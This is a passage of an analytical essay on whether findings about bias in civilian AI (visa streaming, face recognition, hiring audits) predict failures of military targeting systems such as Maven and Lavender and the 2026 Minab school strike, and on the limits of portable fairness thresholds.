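A British visa tool raised a different worry, that past refusals would lead to more refusals. From 2015 the Home Office used a "streaming tool" to rate visa applications green, amber or red, partly on the basis of nationality. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a legal campaign group, challenged it in court. They argued that officials scrutinized red applications more harshly and refused more of them, and that those refusals then helped to justify more red ratings for the same nationalities. The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, before a hearing, without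 accepting the allegations. Amazon's hiring tool may have had the same fault, but the Home Office had deliberately included nationality. Because the case never reached judgment, the strength of the feedback remains unknown.

Age estimation is a more direct case of a commercial product moving to a border. Shops and websites use software that estimates age from a face, and in July 2025 the British government said it would try the method on asylum seekers whose age is disputed. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that differences between demographic groups have been falling among the newest algorithms. In May 2026, NIST ran a test modelled on the "Challenge 25" rule, under which shops ask anyone who looks younger than 25 for identification. The best product mistook 1.7% of minors (give or take 1 point) for people aged 25 or older.

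That figure would be a poor guide to an asylum interview. The shop's rule works because it leaves a margin of seven years, and an adult stopped by mistake can show a driving licence. Many asylum seekers have no documents, which is why their age is in dispute. If officials used the same margin, they would treat many people in their early twenties as children. If they set the threshold at 18, many more 17-year-olds would count as adults and could end up in adult accommodation or detention. A gap between nationalities that was harmless with a threshold of 25 could then determine whether someone is treated as a child or an adult.

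### Which civilian findings held

A forecast based on Gender Shades would have correctly predicted that Black women would fare worst in the British police test and in NIST's 2019 searches, although these involved a different task and a different kind of error. It would have missed East Asian people and older people, whom the civil rights commission also lists. It would also have done little to predict the DHS results, in which adults under 31 had the lowest matching rate in the table, possibly by chance.

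The failure rate of about a third in Gender Shades did not predict the size of the errors in these systems. The British search gave a false positive for 9.9% of Black women at one threshold, and the TSA's identity check failed to match 2% of Black volunteers.

Unrepresentative training pictures are a plausible common cause. In NIST's 2019 tests, some algorithms developed in Asia did not have the large gap between false-match rates for Asian and white faces. This is consistent with the idea that software learns to tell apart the kinds of faces most common in its training pictures, as is IBM's success in retraining its face-analysis product. Neither result shows what is wrong with a particular police or immigration system, and nobody outside government has been able to repair Mobile Fortify and retest it.

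Known wrongful arrests in the United States fit the pattern of false matches but can't confirm it because, as with the civilian case studies, a count of known cases doesn't give an error rate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* says most of these arrests involved people who aren't white, though police also jailed a white grandmother from Tennessee for nearly six months.

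The same article describes a closer civilian parallel, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. Its face recognition system compared customers with a gallery of suspected shoplifters, and staff confronted people the software had wrongly matched, including an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators found more false positives in stores that served mostly Black and Asian communities, and banned the company from using face recognition in its stores for five years. Like Mobile Fortify, Rite Aid's system searched a gallery for matches to people who had not agreed to it, and the dangerous error was also a false match. Rite Aid is therefore a better guide to how ICE's app might fail than the TSA's checkpoints are, even though the TSA and ICE belong to the same department.

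## The record in military targeting

Armed forces rarely publish tests of their targeting software, so people who warn about bias in it have mostly reasoned from civilian systems. In *Does Military AI Have Gender?*, a report for UNIDIR, Chandler (2021) openly applies findings about bias in civilian AI to military systems that were then mostly untried. Details have since emerged about several of these systems and about a missile strike on a school in Iran, so the argument can now be compared with some real failures.

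### The argument, premise by premise

Chandler, SIPRI and writers for the ICRC's blog share an argument with five premises:

1. Civilian AI systems work worse for some groups than for others.
2. This happens because of how people collect data, design models and use the results.
3. Developers of military systems use the same methods, and sometimes the same data and models.
4. War makes the causes of bias worse.
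5. The people who use military systems will not catch all the errors.

They conclude that military AI will put some groups at greater risk than others without good reason.

Many civilian systems work worse for some groups, but Chandler overstates the pattern by claiming that voice recognition, image detection and machine translation all recognize men at higher rates than women. The pedestrian detectors in Li and colleagues' study missed men and women about equally often by day.

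The account of causes is stronger. One of Chandler's examples is ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million internet pictures that developers have used to train image-recognition software. More than half of the pictures came from the United States and Britain, and less than 3% from China and India. Software trained on them labelled a white woman in a white wedding dress as a bride, but a North Indian woman in a wedding sari as performance art. Bode and Bhila add in a post for the ICRC that bias can grow while a system is in use. If the system keeps flagging people of a certain appearance from one neighbourhood and nobody corrects it, those flags can become grounds for flagging more such people.

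Military developers probably use methods similar to those of civilian developers. SIPRI notes that many military systems build on foundation models, large general-purpose models that private companies train.

Whether war makes bias worse depends partly on the enemy. Against a regular army, software can look for uniforms and tanks, which are arguably clearer signs than anything hiring software can find on a résumé. Juliette François-Blouin, writing for the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, explains that fighters without uniforms can't be identified this way, so developers would have to use other criteria, such as age, gender and race. François-Blouin cites a 2009 study in which American cadets responded faster and more accurately to pictures of guns after seeing Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing. Software that learned mostly from pictures of such men with weapons could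 pick up the same association.

Chandler similarly notes that in Afghanistan, age and gender helped determine whom forces treated as an acceptable target. A model that learned from those decisions would probably treat men of fighting age as potential targets, much as Amazon's hiring tool may have copied the decisions of the company's recruiters.

In an ICRC post based on the SIPRI report, Bruun and Bo point out that faster systems leave users less time to notice bias. Experiments can test how far soldiers defer to AI advice.

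Even if all five premises are true, they don't show which group a given system will harm. Chandler expects some systems to overlook women and others to mistake civilian men for combatants.

### Two routes to harm and three legal rules

According to SIPRI, bias can hurt civilians by causing a system to mistake them for targets or to miss them when they are near a target. Three rules of the law of war are relevant to these errors.

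The principle of distinction allows attacks only on combatants, civilians directly taking part in the fighting, and military objectives. It also protects soldiers who are surrendering or wounded. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage. The duty to take precautions requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military and to minimize civilian harm.

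| | A civilian mistaken for a target | A civilian not detected near a target |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Software treats prepaid phones as a sign of a fighter, in a place where migrant workers commonly use them | Software counts too few people around a target because some of them look or move unlike those in its training data |
| Distinction | Someone may attack a civilian | The attack may still be aimed at a lawful target |
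| Proportionality | The civilian may be missing from the estimate of civilian harm | The estimate of civilian harm is too low |
| Precautions | The attacker should have verified the target | The attacker should have checked who was nearby |

An autonomous weapon that misidentifies someone can attack that person directly, whereas a misidentification by a decision support system causes harm only if someone acts on it.

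If a military system missed people at the same rates as the pedestrian detectors in Li and colleagues' study, it would count about 30 of 40 adults near a target but only about 22 of 40 children. A commander who trusted these counts would underestimate civilian harm, especially at a school. Knowing the miss rates would make the counts easy to correct. The rates come from street cameras, so they are only an illustration, not a forecast of any weapon's performance.

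A biased output doesn't automatically break the law. According to SIPRI, whether it leads to a violation of distinction or proportionality depends largely on whether someone should have foreseen the bias, while negligence can be enough to breach the duty to take precautions. Findings of bias in civilian AI may therefore matter legally even if they predict military failures poorly. For example, a commander who knows that civilian detectors often miss children has a reason to test a military detector before relying on it.

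SIPRI's examples of these routes are mostly hypothetical. Experts at its workshop discussed one in which a loitering munition, a weapon that circles until it finds a target, would spare anyone with both arms raised. Participants objected that people surrender in different ways in different cultures. This is a sensible warning to designers, but SIPRI did not measure how often any real system fails to recognize a surrender.

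### Missiles from a new angle

In 2021, US Air Force Major General Daniel Simpson said that an experimental target-recognition program had done badly in a test after the conditions changed. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program estimated that it was 90% likely to be right, but its actual accuracy was "maybe about 25 percent". People sometimes misdescribe this as a fall in accuracy from 90% to 25%. The program had performed well under the original conditions, but Simpson gave no accuracy figure for them.

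In the original data, a sensor viewed one surface-to-surface missile at a slant. The new data came from a different sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above. Because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed, the test can't show how much each affected accuracy. Military Times later described the 25% as accuracy in "real conditions", but Defense One's article doesn't say the test took place in the field.

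This is dataset shift, and it has a close civilian parallel. Chandler describes ObjectNet, a set of photographs that researchers made to test image-recognition software on objects tipped on their sides, seen from odd angles or placed in cluttered rooms. Accuracy fell from 97% on ImageNet to 50–55% on ObjectNet. Anyone who knew this would have had good reason to worry when the Air Force changed the camera angle. The ObjectNet result would have been a worse guide to the size of the failure, since the Air Force program was right only about half as often as the civilian software was on ObjectNet.

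The problem may also be harder to fix in a military system. Defense One notes that driverless-car researchers can respond to such failures by collecting more data. Chinese or Russian missiles are much harder to photograph from many angles than pedestrians, so military developers increasingly use artificial images.

The test involved no people, so it can't show whether the program performs worse for some groups than for others. The program's overconfidence would still matter if a similar system had to identify people, because an operator who saw a confidence of 90% might not look for a second source.

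### Maven in good weather and bad

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to analyse drone footage with AI. Bode and Bhila note that it was originally meant to help label data for the campaign against the Islamic State, so its developers had particular groups of people in mind. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* relays a report that, a week into combat trials, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy.

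Palantir, an American data-analysis company, now supplies the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff plan strikes. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified objects such as tanks about 84% of the time, compared with roughly 60% for Maven, and that Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in snow. The system has had two more years of development since then, so these figures may be out of date.

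The 80% and 60% figures come from different tasks, so the drop doesn't mean that Maven got worse. Accuracy alone also doesn't measure the danger to civilians, because missing a tank and mistaking a bus for a tank both count as errors, but only the second puts the bus passengers at risk of attack.

The snow figure is more useful, because it describes a particular condition. It means an average across all weather could badly mislead a unit that deploys in winter. Bad weather could also create a gap between civilians, because the same software may make more mistakes around a community in snowy mountains than around one on a mild coast. There is no public comparison of this kind, and a civilian audit by race or sex wouldn't provide one.

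### Lavender

The most detailed allegations about software that selects people concern Lavender, a system that Israel's military used in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published an account by Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and that it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects in the first weeks of the war.

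According to the sources, the army approved wide use of the system after staff checked a sample of several hundred flagged people and judged that 90% were linked to Hamas. This figure is a positive predictive value, the share of flags that were correct, not a general accuracy rate. If it held for all 37,000, the system would have flagged about 3,700 people wrongly. Gaza had about 2.3 million inhabitants, so the false positive rate would be about 0.16%, close to the 0.18% in one of the SKYNET tests. Lavender's flags would still be right far more often than SKYNET's because suspected militants made up a much larger share of Gaza's population.

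The real error could be larger, because the sample measured links to Hamas. Hamas also governed Gaza and employed civilians, and a link to it doesn't by itself make someone a lawful target. One source said the people who trained the system had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. The sources also said Lavender sometimes flagged police officers, relatives of militants, and people who had a militant's name or old phone. If this is right, Lavender had the same basic fault as the hospital software that predicted medical costs. Both measured something related to the trait that mattered, which harmed people for whom the two differed.

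The sources said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The officers assumed that a woman on the list was a mistake because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. This check would remove wrongly flagged women but leave wrongly flagged men, so the human review would have put men at higher risk of attack even if the software had the same error rate for both sexes. This is the clearest sign of a gap between subgroups in the cases here, although +972 gives no error rates by sex.

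Israel's military disputes the account. It denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently check that each target is lawful. It has not published the system's data or the sample check, so outsiders can't verify either version. A database could have the same problem with loose labels, because it can also list a civil defence worker as a militant. But it would matter a great deal whether analysts assessed each person afresh or only approved a score.

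### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026), and Iranian state media reported 182, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT.

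US officials have told several news organizations that American forces were responsible. But in July the government had still not directly accepted blame, according to the Associated Press (2026). In April, the Pentagon's investigators sent their findings to Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, but the Pentagon had not published them by November 26. Almost everything known about the cause therefore comes from unnamed officials.

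Most accounts agree that the intelligence was out of date, and the New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation. The United States had listed the building as an Iranian naval facility, but it had since become a school. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its replacement is years behind schedule.

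There were also warnings closer to the strike, in the platform that the Pentagon uses to develop targets. Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated alerts to reverify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

The role of AI is much less certain. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that an unreleased Pentagon review named reliance on Palantir's system as one contributing factor, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff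 who work on preventing civilian harm. The headline puts more blame on AI than the reported findings do.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, who instead blamed the people who compile target lists. They said that the military mostly used AI to find moving or unknown targets, while the Minab compound was probably on a list that analysts had built over decades.

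These accounts may be compatible. If the database listed the school as a naval facility, Maven could have processed the entry correctly and still recommended the school as a target. People would have made the original error, and the software would have helped pass it on. This is a guess that only the Pentagon's findings could confirm.

Haste probably made the error harder to catch. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people work in parallel and choose fixed targets in advance, so this average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to check that targets are legitimate. The military also had an optional procedure for vetting the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone used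 it for the school.

Whatever role AI played, the legal question is largely whether the attacker took all feasible precautions. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to do so. The UN mission went further and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

The Minab case does not show a gap between subgroups, because nobody has compared how often American target lists wrongly include schools that serve different groups, or whether records of some places are more out of date than others. The school also does not fit the pattern of civilians who are overlooked because they leave no data. Reuters reported that it appeared in Iranian business listings, so an internet search might have saved it.

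Intelligence priorities could create a gap, however. The New York Times (2026) reported that Iran's navy had historically been a lower priority for American military intelligence than its missiles. If analysts update low-priority records less often, people who live near old naval sites face more risk than people near missile bases. Thin credit files similarly make some borrowers' scores less reliable, but here an intelligence agency's priorities would determine which group was at risk, so no study of credit or hiring would identify it.

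An ordinary fairness audit could have missed the error too. An auditor who used the target database as the source of correct answers would have marked the school as a correctly identified naval facility. Finding the mistake required checking the database entry against what was actually at the site.

Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Some experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could check targets against public services such as Google Maps and refer anomalies to a person. If such checks work, using more AI would have made the strike less likely, even if Maven did recommend the site.

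### Sorting the cases by cause

| Case | Main reported cause | Evidence of a subgroup gap |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force trial | New sensor, angle and number of missiles | None, because the test involved only missiles |
| Maven tests | Snow and other difficult conditions | None, because the published figures concern objects |
| Lavender, as +972 describes it | Loose definition of a militant, indirect signs and hurried checks | Human checks would have caught errors about women but not men |
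| Minab | Outdated records, ignored warnings and probably haste, with AI's role disputed | None published |

The causes are familiar from civilian AI. Models failed when conditions changed in the Air Force and Maven tests, as they did in hospitals. Lavender reportedly used a poor definition of what it was supposed to find, and Minab involved an outdated record. This supports the prediction that similar faults will appear in both settings.

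The record gives much less support to the prediction that the same groups will suffer. Dark-skinned people, who fared worst in the civilian tests of face recognition, don't appear as a separate group in any of these figures. The one possible gap, in Lavender, concerns men, whereas fears about hiring software have mostly concerned women. This doesn't show that the systems treat groups equally, because there is little public data in which a gap could appear, apart from a few simulated conflicts, which didn't test how language models judge individual people.

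Like the civilian case studies, these four cases aren't a random sample, so they can't establish how common each cause is. A system that misidentified one farmer at a time might never attract attention.

Too little is known about some reported uses to classify them. Chandler discusses a UN expert report that drones in Libya may have hunted down retreating fighters in March 2020. The weapon could recognize targets on its own, but it is unclear whether a person was controlling it, and nothing is known about its machine-learning model. The manufacturer's promotional video showed the drone attacking a square, which is almost no evidence that it could tell a fighter from a civilian.

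### Where civilian fairness fits badly

Sceptics can point out that much military AI is used to detect objects, which have no race or sex. Mistaking a decoy for a missile, for example, does not raise a question of fairness. Most of the experts SIPRI consulted wanted to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as weapons depots, partly because bias matters less with such targets.

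This objection is weaker for buildings whose status depends on how people use them. Participants in SIPRI's workshop considered software that identifies temporary command centres partly by the movement of people around them. Such software could mistake a local religious gathering for military activity. Blanchard and Bruun describe a system that is trained on Western architecture, such as churches, to recognize protected buildings, and so might miss other places of worship. Either error would put some religious groups at greater risk, even though neither system classifies people.

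A more basic objection is that the law of war requires armed forces to treat people differently. They may attack an enemy soldier but not a civilian standing nearby, so demanding equal rates of attack for both would be absurd. Demanding equal rates for men and women also makes little sense if most fighters are men.

Suppose a district has 5,000 men of fighting age, 250 of whom are fighters, and 5,000 women, 10 of whom are fighters. A perfect system would flag 5% of the men and 0.2% of the women, which fails demographic parity. It could achieve parity only by flagging civilians or missing fighters. A system that flagged every man and no women would find 96% of the fighters, but 95% of the people it flagged would be civilians. Its false positive rate would be 100% for men and zero for women, and this gap does indicate a fault. Comparing false positive rates among civilians therefore fits the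 purpose of the principle of distinction much more closely than comparing how many men and women a system flags.

François-Blouin makes the same point in legal terms. A rule that treats men as fighters removes protection from men who aren't, even if most fighters are men.

Equal error rates would not make a targeting system lawful. Software that wrongly flagged one in five civilians in every group would meet one of the two conditions of equalized odds, equal false positive rates, but no commander could responsibly rely on it. Fairness measures are averages over many decisions, while the legality of each attack depends on what the attacker knew and did beforehand, so a low average error rate would not have excused a failure to check the school in Minab.

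The word "bias" also causes confusion. Blanchard and Bruun note that some technical writers use it neutrally, for any tendency of a system to favour certain features. In this sense, a weapon that searches for one type of tank is deliberately biased. SIPRI uses the word only for unintended and unfair differences between groups.

The laws of war prohibit "adverse distinction" based on traits such as race, religion or sex, which is their closest equivalent to a ban on discrimination. Bode and Bhila treat this rule as clearly prohibiting many practices called algorithmic bias. SIPRI is more cautious because, although the rule certainly protects people in an army's power, such as prisoners, experts and states haven't settled whether it applies to choosing targets. Using a biased targeting system may therefore not violate the rule, even if it breaches the duty to take precautions.

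The alternative to a flawed AI system is often a human process that also makes mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people without any AI. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to overlook the school in Minab, because it can take in far more information than human analysts. However, soldiers were better than Maven at recognizing tanks in the 2024 figures. The published comparisons don't break down errors by group, so it is unclear whether humans or AI systems treat civilians more equally.

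Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody will check the result afterwards. An armed force could investigate a random sample of its strikes and record who died, why it selected the target and how old the intelligence was. The status of some of the dead would remain unknown, but the sample would give the first real estimate of which civilians its targeting errors harm most. It would also reveal outdated records, which a comparison by sex or skin tone would not. According to Lewis, armed forces rarely ask for AI features that would help prevent civilian harm, so developers don't supply them.

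## Why an audit made for one use may not hold for another

An armed force could try testing its software for bias with a method from hiring. Under Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, employers in New York City may not use certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the first law in the world to require such audits of commercial products. The audit uses simple arithmetic, so it is easy to see which steps still work when the software selects targets instead of job applicants.

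### The arithmetic of a hiring audit

The auditor takes records of people the tool has assessed and sorts them by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The auditor then calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who move forward, and divides it by the rate of the group with the highest rate to get the impact ratio. The table shows part of an invented example from the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023).

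| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.88 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

The four-fifths rule is the 0.8 warning level that Anzenberg and colleagues applied to language models. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, calls it the dominant American legal test for adverse impact. But New York's rule sets no minimum ratio. In another of the department's examples, 75% of Hispanic men and 25% of Asian women get a "culture fit" score above the median, a ratio of 0.33. The employer must publish that ratio, but Local Law 144 does not stop it from using the tool.

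Native American women are the only group in the table with a ratio below 0.8, and if the employer had selected one more of them, their ratio would have been 0.90. Because they make up less than 2% of the data, the auditor could also leave them out of the ratios by giving a written reason.

Under the law, an employer that has never used a tool can rely on an audit of other employers' records. Once it has used the tool, it can rely on a pooled audit only if it gave the auditor its own records too. Even then, the pooled figures can hide a disparity at one employer. Suppose a tool advances half of the 1,000 men and half of the 1,000 women who apply to a large employer. At a small employer, the same tool advances 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.95 in the pooled data but 0.40 at the small employer.

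Few employers publish audits under New York City's AI hiring law, Local Law 144. Gerchick et al. (2025) found 116 audits by early November 2024, and found them for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. One reason may be that employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers them, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that New York State's Comptroller judged the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. The city agency promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The law was still in effect in August 2026 (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

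### The same audit on a targeting system

Suppose software scans drone footage and flags people who may be fighters. There is no pool of applicants, so the auditor has to decide whom to count. If the auditor calculates flags per appearance in the footage, the rate won't reflect the extra flags in a village that drones film more often. Similarly, a test of Mobile Fortify's software wouldn't measure the effect of whom agents choose to scan.

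In coercive uses, being selected is also a harm. The impact ratio compares each group with the most selected group because, in hiring, that group is the best off. If the software flags 1% of civilians in group A and 2% in group B, A gets a ratio of 0.5 and looks like the disadvantaged group. The auditor could instead count the people who are not flagged, 99% of A and 98% of B. The ratio is then 0.99, well above the 0.80 needed to pass, although the software flags civilians in B twice as often. Software that flagged nobody in A and 20% of civilians in B would also pass, with a ratio of exactly 0.80.

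For tools that give scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but a screening system usually acts only on the highest scores. In the earlier example of equally dangerous travellers with thick and thin files, half of each group would score above the median, so the ratio would be a perfect 1.00. Officers who stopped everyone scoring above 80 would still stop about four times as many people with thin files as people with thick ones.

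Determining group membership is hard even in hiring, because employers lack data on race and gender for most applicants, as PYMNTS notes. New York's rule has audits leave out people whose group is unknown and report how many there were. Under that rule, an audit of drone footage would leave out nearly everyone. An analyst could guess people's groups from their clothes or location, but wrong guesses make a gap in error rates look smaller. Suppose the software wrongly flags 20% of one group and 10% of another of equal size, and the analyst mistakenly assigns a quarter of each group to the other. The measured rates would be 17.5% and 12.5%, a gap of 5 percentage points instead of 10.

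A hiring audit can be done without knowing who would have done the job well, because an impact ratio only compares the rates at which the employer selected people from different groups. Equal rates of flagging aren't the aim in a targeting audit, so the auditor also needs to know which of the flagged people were civilians.

The ratio also weights every selection equally, whether a flag leads to further review or a missile strike. An employer might reasonably tolerate a ratio of 0.8 at an early stage of hiring, when a rejected applicant can try elsewhere. It is hard to see why the same ratio should be acceptable for strikes, or why an auditor should be allowed to leave out small groups.

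A law worded like New York's would exclude much military software. New York's rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Such a rule would not apply if officers treated a program's output as one of several equal sources, as analysts may have done with SKYNET.

An armed force could use the part of the law that lets auditors use test data, and explain where they came from, when employers have too few records. A military tester could film volunteers whose group and role are known, much as the Department of Homeland Security used volunteers to test its airport systems. That would give error rates for each group, but it would take a lot of filming. Even if the software flagged none of 1,000 volunteers playing civilians, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 0.3%,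 which would mean 300 people wrongly flagged in a town of 100,000. The volunteers would also have no reason to run or hide, as real civilians might.

Barach proposes auditing decisions one at a time by changing the details that reveal a candidate's protected traits, running the software again and checking whether the decision changes. In one test, reviewing the 5% of decisions that the method ranked highest identified 55% of the people the software had harmed, compared with 6% for a review based on group membership. This comparison favors the method because Barach defines a harmed person as someone whose rejection would become an acceptance after the same edit.

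The idea suits the law of war, under which each attack is judged individually. The auditor, however, has to separate details that reveal a person's group from details that should affect the decision. On a résumé, a name reveals the group, while a degree is mostly relevant to the decision. But the clothes of a man seen from a drone might indicate both his religion and which side he fights for.

### A threshold from another population

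The four-fifths rule uses the same threshold of 0.8 everywhere, although chance affects the ratio of selection rates more in some settings than in others. Suppose a tool treats everyone alike, and auditors compare a group of 20 people with a very large one. If the tool selects half of all applicants, the small group's ratio will fall below 0.8 by chance about 13% of the time. This happens 39% of the time if the tool selects one in ten, and 82% of the time if it selects one in a hundred.

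Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, examined a harder version of the problem, in which fair results vary from place to place. They simulated cities of 800 people in which a system gave each person a good or bad outcome, such as granting or refusing a loan. They made the system fair in some cities and unfair in others, so they knew the right answer for each. Their audit compares pairs of people with similar qualifications who live in different kinds of neighbourhood, and counts the pairs in which the person living among more members of the protected group got the worse outcome.

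Even a fair system scores above zero on this measure. If two equally qualified people each have a 30% chance of refusal, there is a 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% chance that the system refuses the one in the minority neighbourhood and accepts the other. If each has a 10% chance of refusal, the figure is 9%. (The audit gives little weight to pairs whose neighbourhoods are similar, so its actual scores are much lower.) A fair system's score therefore depends on the city.

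Bad outcomes can also cluster in some districts for legitimate reasons, such as a weak local job market. In some cities the protected group may happen to live in these districts, which raises a fair system's score. In the simulations, this clustering hardly changed a fair system's average score but made scores vary much more between cities.

The researchers set a threshold that only 5% of fair cities without such clusters would exceed. They then applied it to fair cities with clusters and compared the results with those from thresholds set separately for each city.

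| Threshold | Fair cities wrongly flagged if the auditor knows where the protected group lives and how qualified people are | Fair cities wrongly flagged if the auditor has to estimate both |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed from cities without clusters | 21.0% | 9.2% |
| Set for each city | 6.2% | 3.4% |

The last column is closer to what a real audit would achieve. Increasing the sample from 400 to 1,600 people per city reduced the share of fair cities wrongly flagged by the borrowed threshold only from 25.0% to 17.8%. A larger sample makes the measurement of each city more precise, but it doesn't remove the differences between cities.

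Jafta and colleagues compare two of their cities, a fair one that scored 0.0468 and an unfair one that scored 0.0405. Scores above the threshold count as unfair, so the borrowed threshold of 0.0441 misclassifies both cities. No single threshold could classify both correctly, because the fair city has the higher score. Each city's own threshold, 0.0508 for the fair one and 0.0396 for the unfair one, classifies it correctly.

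To set a local threshold, the auditor models how a fair system would treat the city's residents and uses the model to generate hundreds of sets of outcomes. The real system fails if it scores higher than about 95% of them. Before anyone looks at the real outcomes, the regulator must declare which people count as comparable and how much variation between neighbourhoods is legitimate. Under the paper's method, the procedure is the same everywhere but the threshold varies.

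A standard procedure still requires a lot of judgement. In one comparison, the audit detected 46.6% of unfair cities when the researchers treated only broad regional differences as legitimate, and 14.6% when they allowed for finer local ones. Two regulators could follow the same steps and reach opposite verdicts on the same system. In the realistic version, the audit also missed most unfair cities, catching 22.4% with local thresholds and 27.4% with the borrowed one, so a pass is weak evidence that a system is fair.

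These were simulations of civilian decisions, and the declarations would be harder to make in a war. Someone would have to say in advance how many more people the software may legitimately flag in one district than in another, which depends on where the fighters are. If the armed force estimates this from the same intelligence used to train the software, any bias in that intelligence would also affect the declared difference, and the audit would miss it.

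Selbst and colleagues called the general problem the "portability trap" in 2019. What counts as fair depends on the laws, institutions and people in each setting, but programmers value code they can reuse anywhere and may treat fairness as a feature that moves with it. The four-fifths rule, for example, belongs to American employment law, under which an employer can defend a low ratio by showing that its test measures something the job requires. Adopting the four-fifths threshold does not give a border agency an equivalent standard for what would justify a gap between nationalities.

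### Neutral because it can't tell people apart

An audit can also go wrong by testing for bias alone. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) asked 13 versions of eight AI products to rate invented résumés from 1 to 100. The fast version of Grok looked close to neutral on this test. Its average ratings for the two stronger résumés were the same with a name that signalled race and sex as with no name, and its average for the weakest résumé changed by at most 4.8 points.

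Webster then asked for ratings of the same résumés for jobs they didn't fit. The table shows the scores for a human resources manager job.

| Résumé | ChatGPT, fast version | Grok, fast version |
|---|---|---|
| Human resources manager | 83 | 92 |
| Team manager at a bank's call centre | 61 | 92 |
| Senior finance manager | 24 | 89 |

Grok treated names alike because it gave almost everyone a high score. ChatGPT's average scores also changed little with names, by at most 5.3 points, so a system can be nearly neutral and still distinguish between candidates. An audit that changed only the names would not have revealed this difference between the two products. The study tested free versions from 2025 on only three office jobs, so it does not show how these companies' current models perform.

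The same thing could happen with a targeting system, because software that flagged people at random would satisfy equalized odds. Webster links the résumé result to another error that Selbst and colleagues list, the "formalism trap" of reducing fairness to a simple metric.

Some of the models also responded to keywords. Webster wrote a service worker's résumé full of absurd uses of finance terms, such as a mention of overhearing conversations about working capital. The terms strongly affected how some models rated the résumé for a finance director job. An applicant might try this trick to get a better job, and a fighter would have a stronger motive to look for a similar one.

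### The person who gets the advice

Audits usually test software without the people who use it. For example, +972's sources said officers mainly checked that each target Lavender picked was a man. If so, that check left men at greater risk than women, and an audit of Lavender's output alone would have missed the difference.

*What is Human in Judgment?*, the study of West Point cadets, measured how often people accept bad advice. It compared 236 cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were similar in age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

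In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. These figures include rounds in which the advice was right. When the AI was wrong, by the study's estimate, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%.

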